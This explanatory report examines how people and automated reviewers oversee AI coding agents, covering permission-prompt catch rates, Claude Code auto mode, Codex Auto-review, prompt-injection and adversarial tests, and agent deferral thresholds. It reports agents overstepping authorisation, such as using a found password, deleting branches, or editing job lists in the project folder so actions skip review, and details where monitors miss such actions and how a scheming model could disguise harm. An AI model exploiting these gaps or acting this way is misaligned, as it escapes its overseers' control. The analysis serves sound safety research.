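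With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. How far the figure applies to ordinary work is less certain. Engineers might do better than the testers, who had no code of their own to lose. An engineer working on her own company's database has more reason to read the prompt and may recognise the database's name. But engineers might also do worse, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and may have taken more care than usual, and subtler dangers would probably have got past even more of them.

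The design leaves other questions open. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result can't show whether everybody catches one danger in seven or a seventh of people catch nearly all of them. In the second case, a company could choose better reviewers. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor timed the swap, and the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and a low score for people supported its decision to make automated review the new default, which it announced in the same article.

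Two smaller experiments by outside researchers found much higher catch rates. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers shown an ordinary prompt stopped 45% of unsafe requests. Yan's participants stopped 60% of the actions that went beyond their task, but the rate varied widely by action. Of 34 people, 27 refused to let the agent announce their travels publicly, and only 4 refused an unrequested call to the airport. However, violations were common in both studies. They made up half of the requests in the first and 7 of the 18 actions in the second, whereas Anthropic's testers met a single planted danger in a long run of prompts.

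### Sensitivity and response bias

A reviewer may approve a dangerous command because she can't tell it from a safe one, or because she suspects something and approves it anyway. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed, distinguishes these two causes. Gaube and colleagues apply it to people who monitor AI systems.

In the theory's standard model, every command gives the reviewer an impression of danger, which varies from one command to the next along a bell curve. Harmful commands have a curve of the same width, but with a higher average. The distance between the two averages, counted in standard deviations, is her *sensitivity*, *d′*. She refuses whenever the impression exceeds some threshold, and the position of that threshold is her *response bias*, written here as *k*. Both follow from her catch rate *r* and false-alarm rate *f*:

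*d′* = *z*(*r*) − *z*(*f*)

*k* = −½[*z*(*r*) + *z*(*f*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(16%) is about −1. A reviewer with *d′* = 0 is guessing. When *k* is above zero, a reviewer leans towards approving.

As an illustration, take the 13.6% catch rate and suppose that the reviewer wrongly refuses 3% of harmless commands. Then

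*d′* = −1.10 − (−1.88) ≈ 0.8,

and *k* is about 1.5. Shown one harmful and one harmless command side by side, she would pick out the harmful one about 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With a neutral threshold she would catch 65% of the dangers, at the price of refusing 35% of the harmless commands. On these numbers she has some ability to see danger and a strong habit of approving.

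One of the two percentages comes from the paid testers, though, while the other, 3%, comes from Claude Code's ordinary users and includes justified refusals. The testers' sensitivity would be about 1.2 if they refused 1% of harmless commands, and about 0.3 if they refused 8%.

The decline over a session is also hard to interpret because Anthropic's article gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. If they refused 3% of harmless commands throughout, their sensitivity fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, and they had almost stopped telling harmful commands from harmless ones. But if their refusals of harmless commands dropped from 3% to 0.5%, their sensitivity didn't change, and they only became more willing to approve. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the general point that a person's threshold can't be determined from their accuracy and their agreement with an AI.

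Approving nearly everything may even be sensible. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a standard formula for the best threshold. Applied to an agent's commands, it tells the reviewer to refuse when her impression is more than β times as likely to come from a harmful command as from a harmless one, where

β = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*D*/*L*).

Here *p*, *D* and *L* are the chance of harm, the cost of a wrong block and the loss, as before. With *p* = 1%, *D* = $20 and *L* = $10,000, β is about 0.2. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.8 should refuse about 95% of harmless commands in order to catch 99% of harmful ones, which amounts to forbidding the action. If only one command in 10,000 is harmful, β rises to 20, and she should approve almost everything. Her judgment adds little in either case, and asking her to concentrate harder would help only if it raised her sensitivity.

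### Rare targets

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, a problem airports and hospitals faced long before software companies did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found the same pattern with road hazards, baggage scans and mammograms.

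Training does not prevent the effect. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite studies showing it in radiologists and airport security officers. It matters in practice because real targets are even rarer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cases of breast cancer per 1,000 women screened in North America.

Much of the effect is a change in response bias. Chen and Howe report that rarity has consistently made people more willing to answer "nothing there", while studies disagree about whether it also lowers sensitivity. People may also stop searching sooner. Either would help explain why reviewers caught about half of the violations in experiments with many violations, but only 13.6% when a session contained just one. But the studies differed in their participants, tasks and dangers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

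Research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for an occasional event, also found that people are more likely to miss events when they are rare. Participants in those experiments watched for brief signals that they could miss by looking away, so the findings apply better to an engineer who lets her agent run and watches its log scroll past. Research on visual search is more relevant to approving actions one by one, because a permission prompt, like a mammogram, stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on.

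Anthropic's testers may have become less careful because they were tired, or because they had learned from fifty harmless prompts that danger was rare. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, which fits both explanations. A break might restore a tired reviewer, but it wouldn't change her expectation that the agent will rarely do anything dangerous.

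*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed to remove the low-prevalence effect in the laboratory, including making people wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they had not yet examined. A countdown on the "Approve" button is therefore unlikely to be enough. Adding a second person has had mixed results, partly because the second tends to miss what the first missed.

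### Why users reject more plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an earlier article, Anthropic put the figure at about 93% and observed that users pay less attention to each approval as the number of approvals grows. Both figures cover only the prompts that users still see. By June 2026, half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule letting certain shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with nearly all checks switched off.

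Anthropic takes the 39% rejection rate for plans as a sign that people scrutinise them more closely. People might equally reject more plans because more plans are wrong. Most commands an agent proposes are routine, but to write a plan, the agent has to interpret what the user wants, and it can easily get that wrong.

Arithmetic rules out the simplest version of that second explanation. If *q* is the share of plans that are bad, the share that users reject is

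*qr* + (1 − *q*)*f*.

A reviewer who rejects 13.6% of bad plans and 3% of good ones can't reject more than 13.6% of all plans, even if every plan is bad. For users to reject 39% of plans, they must treat plans differently from how the testers treated dangerous commands.

A 39% rejection rate doesn't show that users judge plans well. A user who rejects 95% of bad plans and 2% of good ones would reject 39% overall if about 40% of the plans were bad. A user who rejects only 60% of bad plans and 5% of good ones would also reject 39% if about 62% were bad. A user who rejected plans at random, with a 39% chance of rejecting each one, would have about the same rate.

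There is good reason to expect some improvement, because a plan arrives once per task, in ordinary language, and the user knows better than anyone what she wanted. Rejecting a plan is also easy, since the agent has not yet changed anything, so users may refuse plans over small matters of taste. To measure sensitivity, researchers would have to plant flawed plans among sound ones, as Anthropic did with commands.

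Approving a plan also doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports that experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. This is dangerous, as in the case of the auditor's totals, where the plan to send a summary was fine but the agent departed from it after reading the supplier's note. Reviewing plans is a reasonable way to catch misunderstandings early, but dangerous actions that arise later need another safeguard.

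### Fewer prompts and larger batches

If people tire of prompts, a company could show them fewer. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of the dangers in her first fifty prompts and 5% after that. Over a hundred prompts with the dangers spread evenly, she catches 11%. If the company could pick out the ten riskiest commands and ask only about those, she would catch 17% of the dangers among them. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires in this way and found that oversight improves with more prompts up to a point and then gets worse. Turan names a study of real reviewers as the next step.

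Companies can reduce the number of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing, which confines the agent to set folders and network connections, cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. If a sandbox removed 840 harmless prompts from a set of 1,000 that contained 10 dangerous ones, the dangerous share would rise from 1% to about 6%. The research on rare targets suggests that reviewers would then catch more of the dangerous prompts. However, Anthropic's figure doesn't cover how people responded to the prompts that remained.

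Yan's experiment casts doubt on the expectation that people block a larger share of violations when they have fewer actions to review. One group reviewed all 18 actions. A second reviewed only the 10 that a model had passed on, including all 7 that went beyond the task. These violations made up 39% of the first group's prompts and 70% of the second's, yet the first group blocked 60% of them and the second 54%. The difference is small enough to be chance, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anybody.

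A third group set its own standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the average number of prompts to 10.9, but the group blocked only 40% of the violations. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent then asked about a violation, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the first group. The two groups weren't answering the same prompts, since the third group's rules had already decided some cases, but the third group had the highest approval rate for each of the seven violations. Yan concludes that "ask" only postpones a decision. On private data, "never" would have blocked every violation without stopping any necessary action, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

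Letting people review several actions together also interrupts them less. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's progress at points during a task to confirming everything at the end. This preference doesn't show what share of the agent's errors they would catch.

People who leave all their checking to the end can miss important errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm work with an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes. The agent displayed its plan, its steps and screenshots, and the participants could intervene, but ten of the twelve completed attempts still ended with a wrong answer. Participants complained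 that the record was long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result. In the checkout example, a single check of the finished job was worth doing because it found half of the faults, but the quality of the record limits how well such a check can work.

### Showing consequences

The best evidence for a clearer display comes from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. They split 80 unpaid volunteers into four groups, and each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The first group saw a short description of the action. The second also saw the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third saw the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth saw the same facts as the third, but with a sentence connecting them, for example that the attachment contained data from the raw invoice rows and would now go to the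 auditor. The sensitivity and bias below are calculated from the published counts.

| Display | Unsafe requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | Median time | Sensitivity *d′* | Bias *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 s | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Exact details | 57% | 10% | 23 s | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Instructions and full log | 68% | 12% | 39 s | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Stated consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 s | 1.8 | 0.2 |

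Better displays made people both more discerning and more willing to refuse. Most of the gain came from supplying the missing facts. The final change, from the log to the stated consequence, cut unsafe approvals by about 8 percentage points after adjustment, but the plausible range runs from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. The stated consequence made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30.

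Reviewing a request with the stated consequence takes 17 seconds longer than with the short description, which costs about 42 cents at $90 an hour. People also refuse more harmless requests, which adds about $1.16 per prompt if each refusal wastes $20. At a 1% chance of harm, the stated consequence is therefore worth showing once the possible loss exceeds about $510. This calculation uses catch rates from people who saw a violation half the time, and an engineer who sees one a month will probably do worse with either display.

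The stated consequence also has to be true, which requires software to trace where each file came from. The tracking program that Hossain and colleagues built detected 89% of 120 violations. A reviewer who sees a reassuring summary of a violation the program missed may be worse off than if she had seen only the command.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on twelve people. Participants found errors faster than with the old display, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In interviews, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, it is a reason to judge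 a display by the errors people catch with it, since users can like it and work faster without catching any more.

### Planted test items

Airports make threats less rare for security officers by using software that projects images of guns or bombs onto X-rays of real passengers' bags. The software notifies officers immediately when they have spotted a planted image. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require this system, and that airports also use it to identify officers who detect too few threats. Becker and colleagues report that officers whose monthly score falls below the standard have to retrain, and that detection rates have risen at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not.

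Laboratory results on catch rates are mostly encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in later experiments, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, and these also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues scattered 50 planted targets among several times as many ordinary images. In one of their experiments, students searching for the letters T and O found 74% of the real targets when planted ones were included and 69% when they weren't, and false alarms stayed below 2%.

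Chen and Howe were less impressed when they compared planted items with the Australian practice of having two people examine every mammogram. They kept the total workload equal by giving each image to one person instead of two. The planted items raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Observers found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity, and Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. A shift in bias may still be worth having for an agent's reviewer, because she starts out leaning heavily towards approval and a few more false alarms are acceptable when an action could destroy a database.

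None of these experiments used permission prompts, but an engineering team could copy the method easily enough, since Anthropic's test also used a planted item. The planted command must do nothing if the reviewer approves it. It must also look real, because Riz à Porta and colleagues found that some airport images contain visible flaws, which could weaken the system's effect.

Deciding how many dangerous commands to plant is hard. If a team plants one among every 20 prompts, a reviewer who answers 200 prompts a day sees ten of them. After two working weeks, the team has about 100 results for her, enough to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within ten percentage points. The team can use this estimate as *r* in the expected-cost rule. But the experiments that improved people's performance used far more planted items, at least one in every six images, and copying them would add considerably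 to the workload the team wanted to reduce.

The planted items must also resemble the real dangers. When Becker and colleagues planted only one of the two letters, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. A team that plants only deletions may end up with an engineer who stops every attempt to delete a database table but still approves an email that sends the customer list to a stranger.

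## Automated reviewers in place of permission prompts

A company can also let a second language model answer the permission prompts. Such a reviewer is cheap and doesn't tire, and in Anthropic's test it stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. Suppose a check costs two cents, catches 83% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, and each wrongful block costs $20. If 1% of actions are harmful, the check is worth its cost when a harmful action would cause a loss of more than about $12. For an inattentive person who also blocks 10% of harmless commands, the threshold was about $2,190. The 83% and 0.4% are Anthropic's own figures, and academic tests with vaguer instructions have produced far worse results.

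### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, many actions never reach the reviewing model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the order of the checks:

1. **Rules.** The software allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and commands that the user has specifically permitted. It suspends very broad permissions, such as one for all Python programs, because they would let the most damaging commands skip review.
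2. **Project edits.** The agent may change files inside the project folder without review, since the user can inspect and reverse those changes later.
3. **A fast check.** Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the reviewing model. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. **A slower check.** If the fast check flags an action, the model reads the same material again, reasons step by step, and makes the final decision.

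The reviewer compares the action with more than twenty rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and interfering with shared systems. It then checks for exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit the agent to delete a batch of them. Companies can add their own rules and list the servers they trust. Anthropic has since added "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets outside the company, which the reviewer should block even if the user asks for them.

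When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the decision. The agent may also ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If no user is present, the program stops.

### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. The software removes the agent's explanations because they might persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes tool results, such as web pages and file contents, because they can contain planted instructions (prompt injection), which the reviewer can't follow if it never reads this material. The agent does read the tool results, so a separate program scans them first and warns the agent about suspicious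 text.

The reviewer became worse at catching actions that went too far when Anthropic included the explanations and tool results. It caught the most dangers when it saw only the commands, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, a reviewer that can't see tool results can't determine whether the agent looked up that number or invented it. Anthropic accepted this limitation in March 2026 because withholding tool results helps resist prompt injection. By August, it was giving the reviewer a few selected facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

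### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature, but it starts from a sandbox. The agent can work freely within the sandbox's limits on files and network access, and *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex enforces them. When the agent needs to go beyond those limits, a second Codex agent decides whether to allow it, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes.

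| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Skips review | Read-only tools, permitted commands, project edits | Whatever the sandbox and its rules already allow |
| Reviewer reads | User's messages, commands, selected facts | User's messages, agent's visible messages, commands and their results |
| Reviewer doesn't read | Agent's explanations, tool results | Agent's hidden reasoning |
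| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| At the limit | Return to manual approval | The turn ends |

Codex's reviewer can also run read-only checks. A user who disagrees with a block can approve one retry of that exact action, though the reviewer may refuse it again. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a November 2026 version in which the reviewer ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The reviewer rated each request on how clearly the user had authorised it and how much damage it could do.

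Automated review greatly reduces interruptions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sample of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox and sent 720 to the reviewer, which refused seven. In four of those cases the agent found a safer way, and in three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a similar reviewer, reports that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

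OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had also approved. If those users were right, its false-alarm rate was 0.9%, but users approve nearly everything, so their approval is weak evidence that a request should have been approved.

### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic tested its reviewer on three sets of actions:

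| Test set | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve, such as by using a password it happened to find. The 52 examples came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

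The 17% corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases. To see how far chance could have moved that figure, one can ask which true miss rates *p* would put nine misses within about two standard deviations of the expected number. The limits are the solutions of

|9/52 − *p*| = 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/52),

which are 9.4% and 29.7%. At the lower rate Anthropic should have seen about five misses, and at the higher rate about fifteen. The reviewer might thus miss one overeager action in eleven or nearly one in three. The false-alarm rate is much more certain, at between 0.3% and 0.5%, because it rests on 10,000 actions.

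The slower check reduced false alarms but increased misses because it reviews only the actions that the fast check flagged. It can release those actions but can't stop any that the fast check let through. The fast check flagged 93.4% of the overeager actions and the slower one upheld about 89% of those flags, so about 83% were blocked (0.934 × 0.89). Among harmless actions, the fast check flagged 8.5% and the slower one upheld about 5% of those flags, so about 0.4% were blocked.

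Auto mode would be hard to use without the slower check. An agent that sent only harmless actions to the reviewer would be blocked twenty times in about 235 actions with the fast check alone, compared with about 5,000 with both checks. But adding the slower check also lets more harmful actions through, which matters when a mistake could cost a lot. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and would cost $10,000, the extra misses add about $1.04 of expected harm per action. The slower check is then worth using only if each false alarm it prevents would have cost more than about $13. A false alarm that only makes the agent try another route probably costs less than that, so the fast check's stricter decision would be better for these actions.

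In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

### Harm in real sessions

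Anthropic later compared auto mode with manual approval in ordinary use. It studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged and whose users had agreed to share their data. A model graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action and how severe any harm was, on a scale from 0 to 10 where 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Manual approval also did worse at every other level of severity.

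The comparison favours auto mode, but users chose their own mode, and those with dangerous work may have preferred manual approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so some of the 6.3% may reflect harder jobs. On the other hand, auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives the agent more opportunities to cause harm.

Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the software flags each kind of session. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode would no longer look safer. Anthropic's article gives neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions. The best way to find out which mode is safer would be to assign them at random for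 similar work.

### Adversarial tests

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode with synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Across the shared attacks and a second set that Anthropic had no access to, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement also held on the second set alone, where the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in normal use, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses.

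Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection for Anthropic with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded, on average, when Anthropic's latest models ran without auto mode, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about reviewers, since attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. However, full access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly afterwards, so the 5.8% figure may be out of date.

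Repeating a scenario gives less information than trying a new one. Even 72 scenarios without a success don't rule out a success rate of about 4% in other scenarios. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, would like to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem but wants more independent confirmation.

### Ambiguous instructions

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of auto mode, found a much higher miss rate. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 tasks in which an agent has to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or code branches. The requests range from exact commands to hints such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". A fixed answer key lists what the agent may touch in each task.

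| | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| The 160 that the reviewer checked | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |

Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from edits to project files, which skip review. The test environments kept their lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited the list instead. Auto mode allowed all 51 unauthorised edits of this kind. Skipping review is reasonable for ordinary code, which the user can inspect before release, but less so for a file that controls a running system.

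The actions were also harder to judge. Somebody had recognised each of Anthropic's 52 examples as going too far. In AmPermBench, the right and wrong targets look almost alike, such as two jobs with the same ticket number but different owners. The reviewer blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it checked and 32% of the authorised ones, so its sensitivity (*d′*) was about zero, no better than guessing. Anthropic's corresponding figures of 83% and 0.4% imply a sensitivity of about 3.6. Ji and colleagues do not regard the two results as contradictory, because Anthropic measured ordinary work and AmPermBench is a deliberate stress test.

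Yang and colleagues repeated the test in November 2026 and found that the reviewers missed 54% of unauthorised actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. These figures can't be used to rank the products, because each reviewer judged a different agent's actions. A more basic difficulty was that 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool result. For example, under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the user had never said so.

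The researchers then added a statement of what the agent was allowed to touch, such as files in the test environment that belonged to a certain user and project. On the same actions, misses fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarms from 10–42% to 2–3%. The statement helped the agents even more, and none of them proposed an unauthorised action in 384 new runs. Clear limits at the start of a job may therefore prevent more harm than a better reviewer. However, the researchers took their statements from the answer key, and an engineer writing her own will sometimes forget something.

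Yang and colleagues also measured how withholding tool results affects reviewers. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier result. In tests of several models using a common checking procedure, reviewers that knew the limits but hadn't read the results missed 60% of wrong cancellations, compared with 4% when they had the results. This counts against Anthropic's design, but the test didn't include the danger that the design guards against, which is instructions planted in the material the reviewer reads.

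### Shared blind spots

The main objection to automated review is that the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose each misses the danger in 10% of risky situations. If their failures are independent, both miss it in 1% of situations. If they fail in exactly the same situations, both miss it in 10%, and the reviewer adds nothing. The agent and reviewer are often closely related, and in AmPermBench the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did both jobs.

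A high catch rate on planted commands doesn't answer this objection, because a person or another program chose those commands. The agent's real mistakes are actions that it judged acceptable, and a similar model may judge them acceptable too. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of real overeager actions and 5.7% of synthetic leaks, which fits the objection, but leaks may also be easier to recognise. A more direct test would compare how often a reviewer misses mistakes made by its own company's agent and by a competitor's.

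Trębacz and colleagues reply that the two models have different jobs. The agent is trying to finish the task, so it may treat a permission check as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should go ahead. Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations so that the reviewer can't be swayed by them. Both measures make the reviewer's judgment more independent, but they don't give it knowledge that both models lack.

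Running the reviewer on a different or stronger model has not reliably helped either. In the November test, Codex's agent and reviewer ran on different models, and the reviewer still missed 93% of unauthorised actions. In a repeat of the same decisions with a stronger reviewer model, misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 with a stronger model, but that model refused to answer every time it was asked for the slower check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False alarms on a separate set of 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134. The models in these tests mostly lacked information, which a more capable model couldn't make up for.

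A more promising reply is to give the reviewer evidence that doesn't come from either model's judgment. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes running a command in a sandbox first and showing the reviewer a short report of its effects. It describes two commands that auto mode allowed because the user had asked for exactly those. One also overwrote source code, and the other also deleted three database tables. When the report showed these effects, the reviewer blocked both commands. On one set of tests, a typical decision took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without the report. This method suits the checkout agent's database changes better than its emails, because a trial run can't show what a stranger would do with the customer list.

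Limits that involve no judgment are another protection. OpenAI requires its staff to run Codex in the sandbox and restricts which websites Codex can reach. A reviewer's blind spot then matters only for requests to go beyond those limits.

None of these measures fully protects against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which researchers call scheming. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review isn't a defence against it, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox. They and Anthropic recommend also monitoring the agent's reasoning, which can reveal a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action.

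Anthropic's paid testers caught only 5% of the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer missed, so human review is not a simple fix for shared blind spots either.

### Actions that people should still review

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. The engineer can do this without leaving auto mode by writing a rule that makes the agent ask her before it restarts the real shop or changes its database. Auto mode won't approve those actions for her, and it won't approve certain deletions of critical folders either.

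Whether her review is worth the interruption depends on how carefully she reads. If 1% of such actions are harmful and the automated reviewer catches 83% of the harmful ones, about one in 580 of the actions it allows is still harmful. If a prompt costs one dollar and she catches 5% of the remaining harmful actions, as the testers did, the prompt is worthwhile only when the possible loss exceeds about $11,000. If she catches half of them, that threshold falls to about $1,200.

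## Agents that stop and ask

The automated reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested mostly lacked information that only the user had, such as which files the agent was allowed to touch. The agent could have asked for that information. An agent that asks starts the oversight itself. It estimates how likely it is to be right about what the user wants or about whether the next step will work. If the estimate meets a threshold, it proceeds. Otherwise it asks a question or defers, handing the decision to a person. Asking makes sense when the agent is unsure what the user wants, because the user knows the answer. If the agent is unsure whether a step will work, it makes sense to defer only when the user can judge that better than the agent can.

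### Chow's rule

The threshold goes back to 1970, when Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition program should refuse to classify something. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a refusal cost *c*. If the program's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering costs 1 − *p* on average. The program should therefore refuse whenever 1 − *p* is greater than *c*, or

*p* < 1 − *c*.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with *c* = 0.2, where the program answers only when it is more than 80% sure. For the checkout agent, *c* is the cost of a question divided by the cost of a mistake. If a question takes $10 of the engineer's time and a failed repair costs $50, *c* is also 0.2, so the agent should ask unless it is more than 80% sure.

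*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being the best rule when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of case. An agent could similarly have one threshold for restarts and a stricter one for database changes.

### Calibrated confidence

An agent's confidence is calibrated if about 80% of the cases it gives 80% confidence turn out well, and likewise at every other level. In a long job, it isn't obvious what it means for a single step to turn out well, since many routes can lead to a good repair. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore uses the result of the whole job, so the agent's confidence at each step should match the probability that the job eventually succeeds, given everything that has happened so far.

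The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, an evaluator groups the cases by reported confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups. Suppose the checkout agent has attempted 20 repairs:

| Reported confidence | Repairs | Successes | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
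| 90% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0.30 |
| 70% | 6 | 3 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.00 |

The calibration error is

(10/20 × 0.30) + (6/20 × 0.20) + (4/20 × 0.00) = 0.21.

With the 80% threshold, this agent goes ahead with the ten repairs it rates 90% likely to succeed. Four of them fail, costing $200. Asking the engineer about all ten would have cost $100, so she would have saved money if her answers had prevented the failures. The threshold was right for the costs, but the agent's estimates were too high. She could correct for this by treating a reported 90% as 60%, if she has enough past cases and the agent doesn't change.

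Besides having a low calibration error, the agent has to give higher confidence to the repairs that work than to the ones that fail. An agent that reported 55% for every one of these repairs would have a calibration error of zero, because 11 of the 20 succeeded, but its reports wouldn't help her decide which repairs to check.

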